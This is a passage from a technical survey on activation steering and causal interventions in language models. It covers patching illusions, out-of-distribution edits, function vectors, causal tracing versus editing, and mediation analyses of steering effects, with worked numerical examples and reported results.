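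Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They trained a direction in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP so that patching along it would make the model choose the wrong name. The patch reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching all of the MLP's hidden units increased it by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the hidden units' activation space have no effect on the MLP's output. When they patched only along the part of the direction that affects the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

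*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this last check would also reject good directions. In the three-unit network, the direction that carries the signal is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By the paper's calculation, patching with this part gives 1.8 instead of 5.

Wu and colleagues leave the part at its reduced length in their calculation. Patching along the line it spans requires scaling it to length one, which makes the output 5. The check still can't separate the good direction from the illusory one in this network, because the illusory direction also gives 5 after the same scaling, and without scaling it gives 2.6, more than the good direction. So Wu and colleagues are right that the check is weak, though the details of their example depend on the scaling.

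Wu and colleagues also point out that the learned direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference, because a component that contributes to the answer along with others can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues' more basic objection is to the word "illusion", because they see such effects as real facts about how networks represent information.

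Much of this dispute is about whether a successful patch should show only that the direction can change the output, or also that the MLP normally carries the order of the names. The patch is enough to show the first, but the result from patching the whole MLP is strong evidence against the second. A larger effect from one direction than from the whole activation is a useful warning sign of an illusion, but not proof. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the residual-stream direction Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine also had a larger effect (140.7%) than the whole activation there (123.6%). The size of the edit doesn't reveal an illusion either, because a patch along one direction never moves the activation further than copying the whole donor activation would.

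### Edits outside the natural range

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common edits, including mean-difference edits and learned interchanges, produce activations unlike those from ordinary inputs. Some of these differences are harmless because they don't affect the later layers. Others activate a hidden pathway and can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

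Suppose a network's activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One of its hidden units computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The unit outputs zero for all four activations. The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, and this alone makes the network answer "A". The edit does not show that the network recognises class A by the mean difference, because it works through a unit that outputs zero on the real examples of class A.

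Measuring how far an edited activation lies from natural ones can fail to show whether the edit works through a pathway the model normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this measure in four language models by planting hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which successful edits depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, the distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than guessing at identifying these edits, because successes through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

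Liu and Chen ran a better test further downstream. They reran each edit while clamping every later MLP neuron to the range it normally has when the model gives that answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

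The problem seems to be rare in GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, where at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their usual range. The figure was about 30% in one test of subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5 7B, but Liu and Chen had deliberately kept the learned interchange away from the directions that normally carry the information. The result suggests that an optimiser can find an abnormal route if the normal one isn't available, and is weaker evidence about ordinary steering.

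### Different vectors with the same effect

Even when steering works through normal pathways, other vectors may have the same effect. Adding a small edit αv to the activation changes the logits by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, adding α(v + v₀) has approximately the same effect as adding αv. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) conclude in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour alone can't identify a unique steering vector.

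They tested this on five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in a Llama and a Qwen model. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector made little difference to the trait scores. Two methods of computing a sentiment vector for Llama produced vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) but had similar effects. But the scores would also be similar if both vectors had only weak effects at the strength tested. The mathematical argument is stronger than these experiments, although it requires directions that the later layers at least approximately ignore.

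Two vectors can have the same effect when added but different effects when projected out. Suppose the output depends only on the first entry of h = (h₁, h₂). Adding (1, 0) then has the same effect as adding (1, 1). But projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, h₂), which removes all the information the output depends on, while projecting out (1, 1) leaves (h₁ − h₂)/2 in the first entry. Someone who has validated a "spider" vector only by adding it therefore doesn't know whether projecting it out will remove the spider concept. This limits what we can infer about how the model represents a concept, but a vector that steers well is just as useful if other vectors have the same effect.

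### Steering towards a letter instead of a meaning

A steering vector can also control something other than the concept it is supposed to represent. This is a particular risk with multiple-choice questions, because each answer is paired with a letter. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) computed vectors from questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in some setting, with the answers labelled A, B and C in that order. They then kept each vector fixed and changed only which letter went with which answer.

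With the original labels, steering raised the log-probability of the target answer relative to the alternative by 4.63 on average. When A, B and C instead stood for expected, taboo and normal, the vector still raised the score for the old target letter by 3.00 but lowered the score for the intended meaning by 0.33. The effect on the letter was larger than the effect on the meaning under all five new labellings. The letter effect also carried over to other sets of labels, so a vector that had favoured "C" tended to favour "Z" among X, Y and Z. A component with only 15.4% of the vector's squared length kept 96.3% of this effect.

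Steering followed the meaning more than the letter on a dataset of everyday moral judgements. On a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, it followed the letter overall, but not in the Qwen model. Gao and colleagues show that success with one fixed set of labels isn't enough to tell whether the vector changed the judgement or just the choice of letter, though they don't show that steering always works through labels.

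A vector can also track how likely an answer already was. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a vector built to favour correct answers in Gemma 3 4B favoured whichever answer was already likelier, even when that answer was wrong. On a test set where the model is usually right, such a vector would look like a direction for correctness.

### Controls for a causal claim

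Eftekharizadeh proposes a general standard for controls. The comparison edit should match the real one as closely as possible, but without the identity of the variable under study. The evidence for the claim is then

specific effect = effect of the real edit − effect of the comparison edit

In the study of expert hints, a hint naming a wrong option made three models choose it 64–68 percentage points more often, but the models' explanations attributed the answer to the hint in at most 1.8% of cases. Eftekharizadeh then looked for evidence that the model used the hint internally while explaining itself. In one model, a direction for the hinted option accounted for 95% of the variance in the quantity it was fitted to predict. Editing along that direction had a clear effect, which in all three repetitions was larger than that of a random direction matched to the spread of the activations.

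As a stricter control, Eftekharizadeh fitted another direction with the same procedure after scrambling the labels, so it contained no information about which option the hint had named. Edits of similar size along this direction produced 61–76% of the original effect. This changed the conclusion, because it meant that most of the effect did not depend on which option the hint named, possibly because the procedure finds directions along which activations vary a lot, and later layers tend to respond to those whatever the labels are.

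For the claim that a model uses its "spider" direction to count legs, a convincing set of controls would include the following:

1. Choose the layer, direction and strength on one set of prompts, and test them once on another. Otherwise the researcher may simply be reporting the best of many attempts.
2. Compare the edit with a random direction and with one fitted to scrambled animal labels. Report how far each edit actually moves the activation.
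3. In an interchange, compare an "ant" donor with another "spider" donor and with a neutral one. If they all change the answer by similar amounts, the effect comes from inserting a foreign activation and not from the animal.
4. Change the form of the answer, for example from numerals to words or from one set of option letters to another, without recomputing the direction.
5. Patch the whole activation at the same site, and check whether the edit makes later neurons behave in ways they don't on ordinary prompts.
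6. Change the animal in the prompt while clamping the "spider" and "ant" coordinates at their original values. If the number of legs still changes, the information has another route to the answer.

Passing these controls makes the claim much more credible but can leave other explanations open. Eftekharizadeh reports that a fourth model in the study of hints passed the main comparison on one measure, but also reports two problems with that result. The real and comparison edits differed in size, and changing the hint also changed whether the hint agreed with the model's answer. A failed control shows only that this edit at this site didn't establish the claim. The model might still use the same information in another direction, at another layer, or in a form that no single direction captures.

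## Choosing where to steer, and explaining why steering works

An activation can pass all of these controls and still be a poor place to edit. The controls test whether the model uses the activation on ordinary runs, not whether changing it will work. Researchers often assume that if the model uses an activation, it is also a good place to steer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a pipeline that first finds the responsible component and then steers it.

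### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used mediation to build a vector that makes a model perform a task. They started with prompts containing ten examples of the task, such as words paired with their antonyms. The method works as follows:

1. Average each attention head's output at the last token over many such prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is, and run the model on it.
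3. Run it again with one head's output set to its average from step 1. The rise in the probability of the right answer is that head's indirect effect.
4. Rank the heads by their average effect across all tasks. For the task of interest, add up the average outputs of the top heads. The sum is the function vector.

They used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. They then gave each model a new word without any examples and added the vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures count only words that the model got right when it had ten examples. Adding the whole layer's average activation instead of the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%.

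The ranking determines what goes into the vector, but not where to add it. The top heads are spread across several layers, but Todd and colleagues added the heads' combined output at a single layer. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* is therefore good evidence that mediators are a good source of steering vectors, but weaker evidence on whether they are the best sites for an edit. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies the same ranking to models that process images and text.

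### Tracing a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the second question directly. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to choose a layer for ROME, their method for replacing a fact by changing the weights of one MLP block. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, edited each one at several layers, and checked whether the edit worked best where tracing had the largest effect. With P for the probability of the new, false answer, they measured success as

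rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in this score, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation of −0.13).

Tracing contributed so little partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained. Across these conditions, the layer alone explained 58.5% on average. Tracing was most informative when the edit had to produce the true answer from a prompt with a noised subject, which is the situation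 tracing creates.

Tracing may still help to choose the token. It points to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

### Why both results can be true

A function vector is built from the chosen heads' average outputs during the task, so it would be useless if those heads carried no information about the task. ROME instead computes whatever change at the chosen layer will produce the new answer. This works even if the layer never stored the old fact, because later layers receive the change through the residual stream.

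Suppose two heads write to the residual stream, and the model performs a task when the stream's component along a direction g is 4. Head A outputs 4g when the prompt shows the task and nothing otherwise, while head B's output never changes, so patching identifies A as the mediator. The mean-difference vector is 4g at A and zero at B, so steering with it works only at A. Optimisation can find a vector that adds 4g at either head, provided that B's output weights allow it to write along g.

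Wang and Veitch (2025) found this pattern in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* when they tried both kinds of edit on the same heads. They repeated inference-time intervention, an earlier experiment on truthfulness, in Alpaca 7B. The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, picks the 16 heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and adds a mean-difference vector to each. Editing these heads gave much better results than editing random sets of 16.

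Wang and Veitch then trained an edit for each set of heads to favour true answers over false ones. Randomly chosen heads now often did as well as those chosen by probes, and both came close to the result of training the output weights of every attention block. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were just as effective, and none of them had an accurate probe.

This shows that a successful optimised edit is very weak evidence that the model normally uses the edited site, though it isn't a direct test of mediators, since probes pick heads by correlation. It also suggests that probe-chosen heads look special under mean-difference steering because the probe and the vector come from the same activations, and a head with a poor probe probably also has a noisy vector.

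### Scoring heads on whole responses

Patching experiments usually score a head by its effect on one token, but a style or an attitude is spread over a whole response. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) therefore scored heads by their effect on long responses. They used SOLAR 10.7B, OLMo 2 13B and Qwen1.5 14B, with 50 pairs of prompts for each task.

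For style transfer, the two prompts in a pair ask for an answer in prose or in verse to a question such as "What is truth?" For sycophancy, the user presents a haiku, says "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku", and asks for a critique. (A third task was inducing refusals.) The model first answers both prompts. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues then run it on the prose prompt with one head's output copied from the verse run, and calculate

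score = log P(verse response) − log P(prose response)

where both probabilities come from the patched run. The formula doesn't subtract the same difference for the unpatched run, but that difference is equal for every head, so the ranking stays the same. The log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens, about 128 of them here. A head can therefore rank highly by making every token slightly more likely, even if it has no large effect on any of them.

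Patching each head separately takes many runs. Attribution patching approximates all the scores at once by multiplying the gradient of the log-probability difference by the change in each head's output. Its rankings were as good as those from patching each head separately.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered the top k% of heads in three ways. They added α times the mean difference between verse and prose prompts, overwrote each head's output with α times its average on verse prompts, or used a trained edit called ReFT. They tried twelve values of k and ten of α. A response counted as a success only if another model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave it full marks for the concept, relevance and fluency.

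Averaged over all models, tasks, steering methods and settings, the success rate was 40% for heads chosen by patching, 34% for heads chosen by probes and 27% for random heads. Ranking heads by the effect of setting their output to zero gave 26%, no better than chance. The averages for SOLAR show how much depends on the steering method:

| Task and edit (SOLAR) | Patching | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
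| Sycophancy, add the difference | 79% | 71% | 60% |
| Sycophancy, overwrite with the average | 46% | 61% | 39% |
| Verse, add the difference | 46% | 15% | 13% |
| Verse, overwrite with the average | 13% | 33% | 5% |

Heads chosen by patching worked much better for adding a verse vector, but heads chosen by probes worked better for overwriting a head's output. This is surprising, because patching also scores heads by overwriting their output. One possible reason is that most of the steering settings overwrite a head's output with several times its average, which is far from anything in the patched runs.

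The choice of heads mattered less with ReFT, the trained edit, as one would expect from Wang and Veitch's results. At least one of the three mediation rankings significantly beat the baseline in 44% of comparisons with ReFT, compared with 94% when adding the mean difference and 78% when overwriting.

These averages include many settings that nobody would choose in practice. At the best settings, adding the mean difference to at most 9% of heads succeeded on 94–96% of the verse prompts and all of the sycophancy prompts in every model. But on sycophancy, steering a random 3% of heads could also reach 100%, so a better ranking of heads could improve little.

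The rates also come from the same prompts used to rank the heads and derive the vectors. On new prompts, success fell to 20–80% for verse and 10–30% for sycophancy, depending on the model. The sycophancy vector may transfer poorly because it represents a switch from a user who loves the haiku to one who hates it, so a steered model that becomes more critical may just be agreeing with a different user. The new prompts instead tested whether the model goes along with an expert's opinion.

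On some models and tasks, steering every head with α = 1 worked about as well as steering only the chosen heads, although it sometimes made responses less fluent or relevant. It did little harm to general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, while the most selective rankings tended to cause the largest losses. Steering fewer heads doesn't necessarily do less harm, since each head may need stronger steering.

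### What a ranking of heads leaves open

Choosing sites by a sensible rule may matter more than which sensible rule is used. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), two rules for choosing which units of Gemma 2 9B to steer scored 83.96 and 83.12, while random units scored 79.08.

Choosing carefully where to steer also doesn't ensure that a vector represents the intended concept. Gao and colleagues repeated their multiple-choice test, adding vectors only to heads chosen by probes. Steering followed the answer's old position more than its meaning, as it had with vectors in the residual stream.

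Which components mediate a behavior can also depend on how the model answers. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) patched the attention heads of Gemma 4 26B on a test of abstract relations, then set the three with the strongest effects to zero. Accuracy fell to chance when the model answered directly, but returned to 100% when it could reason in writing first. Steering those heads might therefore have little influence over the written reasoning.

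Patching one head at a time also reveals little about how the heads work as a group. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) therefore tests sets of top-ranked heads together, replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages. It looks for a small set that is both necessary and sufficient before steering.

### Function vectors in 36 models

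Todd and colleagues tested only a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 14 model families were GPT-J, Pythia, Amber, Falcon 3, Gemma 2 and several versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo.

They compared function vectors with task vectors on eleven tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation. In this study, a task vector is the whole activation at one layer from a prompt with five examples, and it overwrites the activation in a prompt without examples. This method doesn't rank heads. The table gives the share of model–task combinations in which each method reached a given fraction of the accuracy with five examples.

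| Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The default row probably understates how well the method works, because those runs used at most 16 heads in models of up to 14 billion parameters and at most 64 in larger ones. Todd and colleagues had used 50 in Llama 2 13B and 100 in Llama 2 70B. The tuned row is biased upward, because Da Silva and colleagues chose the best layer, strength and number of heads after seeing the test results. Even so, tuned vectors failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of combinations.

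Some tasks also needed many more heads than expected if only a few mediate the task. Vectors for translating from English worked better with 64 or 128 heads than with 32 or fewer. In Mistral v0.3 7B, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads. It kept improving up to 512, half of the heads in the model, so ranking the heads was of little use for finding where to steer.

Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture, including the number of layers and heads, but found no clear pattern. A third method in the study, DoLa, compares the predictions of different layers instead of adding a vector. It improved truthfulness scores in the original Llama and in Pythia, but hardly at all in the other models.

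Newer work changes this picture only a little. In 2026, Nadaf found that function vectors transferred well between prompt templates, but tested only six models. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested three, and their results also varied with the model and the task. The newest models in "Steering off Course" date from late 2024, so its failure rates may not apply to current models. It still seems necessary to test a function vector on the model it will be used with.

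### Patching inside a steered run

Mediation analysis can also help explain how a steering vector works. Here the treatment is the vector, and the prompt stays the same. A researcher runs the model with and without steering, copies activations between the two runs, and checks how much of the change in output those activations account for.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the circuits through which steering vectors control refusal in three small open-weight models. They estimated the importance of each connection between components with a gradient approximation, then tested the resulting circuits by holding all other connections at their unsteered values. About a tenth of the connections accounted for most of the steering effect.

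In two of the models, a mean-difference vector and two trained vectors pointed in fairly different directions, but their circuits overlapped heavily, and the circuit found for one vector also worked for the others. This fits the earlier point that different vectors can have the same effect, and adds that they can do so through the same components. Random circuits of twice the size did badly, so the overlap doesn't come just from including enough connections. A vector for an unrelated behaviour would be a more informative comparison, because any vector added at the same layer may have to act through some of the same components.

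Cheng and colleagues also froze parts of the attention blocks at their unsteered values. Freezing the attention weights, which determine how much each head draws from each position, made little difference. Freezing the content that the heads copy from those positions removed much more of the steering effect, so the vectors seem to act mainly by changing that content. These experiments actually intervene on the mediators, but they cover only one concept and one steering layer per model.

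### Changed confidence or a changed decision rule

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about a model that can decline to answer. Steering might raise the model's confidence in its answers or lower the confidence the model needs before answering.

Researchers gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option, "5", for abstaining. They measured confidence as the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. Using only questions the model had answered correctly, they built the steering vector by subtracting the average activation for 25 low-confidence cases from the average for 25 high-confidence ones. They then added positive and negative multiples of the vector to the model's activations on 500 other questions. The abstention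 rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest negative steering to 7.0% with the strongest positive steering.

To explain this change, Kumaran and colleagues defined two mediators. The confidence shift M₁ is the change in the highest probability among the four answers minus the change in the probability of abstaining. For the policy shift M₂, they fitted one curve to the steered runs and another to the unsteered runs, each predicting abstention from the highest answer probability. M₂ is the gap between the two curves at the confidence level of the question. With X for the steering strength, they fitted

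M₁ = a₁X
M₂ = a₂X
logit P(abstain) = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂

where logit P is log(P / (1 − P)). The total effect of steering on this scale was −0.82. The path through confidence, a₁b₁, was −0.55, or 67.1% of the total, and the path through policy, a₂b₂, was −0.22, or 26.2%. These shares look as if they leave only about 7% for everything else, but the direct effect c′ was −0.32, or 39% of the total. As Kumaran and colleagues note, the parts needn't add up on a logistic scale, so the percentages aren't shares of a whole.

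The researchers set only the steering strength. They measured both mediators and entered them in a regression, but held neither fixed. The experiment gives strong evidence that the vector changes how often the model abstains, and that the answer probabilities change along with it. To read the 67.1% as a causal effect, we have to assume that steering changes nothing else that affects both the mediator and abstention. That assumption is hard to defend for a vector added to the residual stream.

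A more basic problem is that M₁ is closer to a finer measurement of the decision than to a cause of it. The model chooses its most probable option, so it abstains whenever "5" is more probable than the best answer. The starting gap between these two probabilities and M₁ together determine the outcome. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.40 and "5" has 0.50, and steering changes these to 0.48 and 0.41. Then M₁ is 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17, which moves the gap from −0.10 to 0.07, and the model answers. M₂ has a similar weakness, because its curves are fitted to the abstentions themselves.

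The vector could also just represent a preference for or against the option "5". Relabeling that option without recomputing the vector, as Gao and colleagues did with answer letters, would test this.

Other results in the study don't have this overlap between mediator and outcome. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence on the same questions without an option to abstain, and it predicted later abstention in all four models they analysed. In GPT-4o, its standardised effect was about ten times that of question difficulty. This is good evidence that confidence and abstention are linked, but it is a correlation.

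Intervening on the mediator would support a stronger claim. A researcher could find an internal reading that tracks confidence on prompts without an abstention option, then steer the model while clamping that reading at its unsteered value. If steering then hardly changed how often the model abstained, most of the steering effect would pass through the reading. The clamp has to act before the model computes its answer probabilities, because fixing those would also fix the decision. Any remaining effect might come from a changed decision rule or from confidence stored elsewhere. To attribute it to the rule, the researcher would need to find a second activation that represents the threshold and show that changing it alone changes how readily the model abstains.
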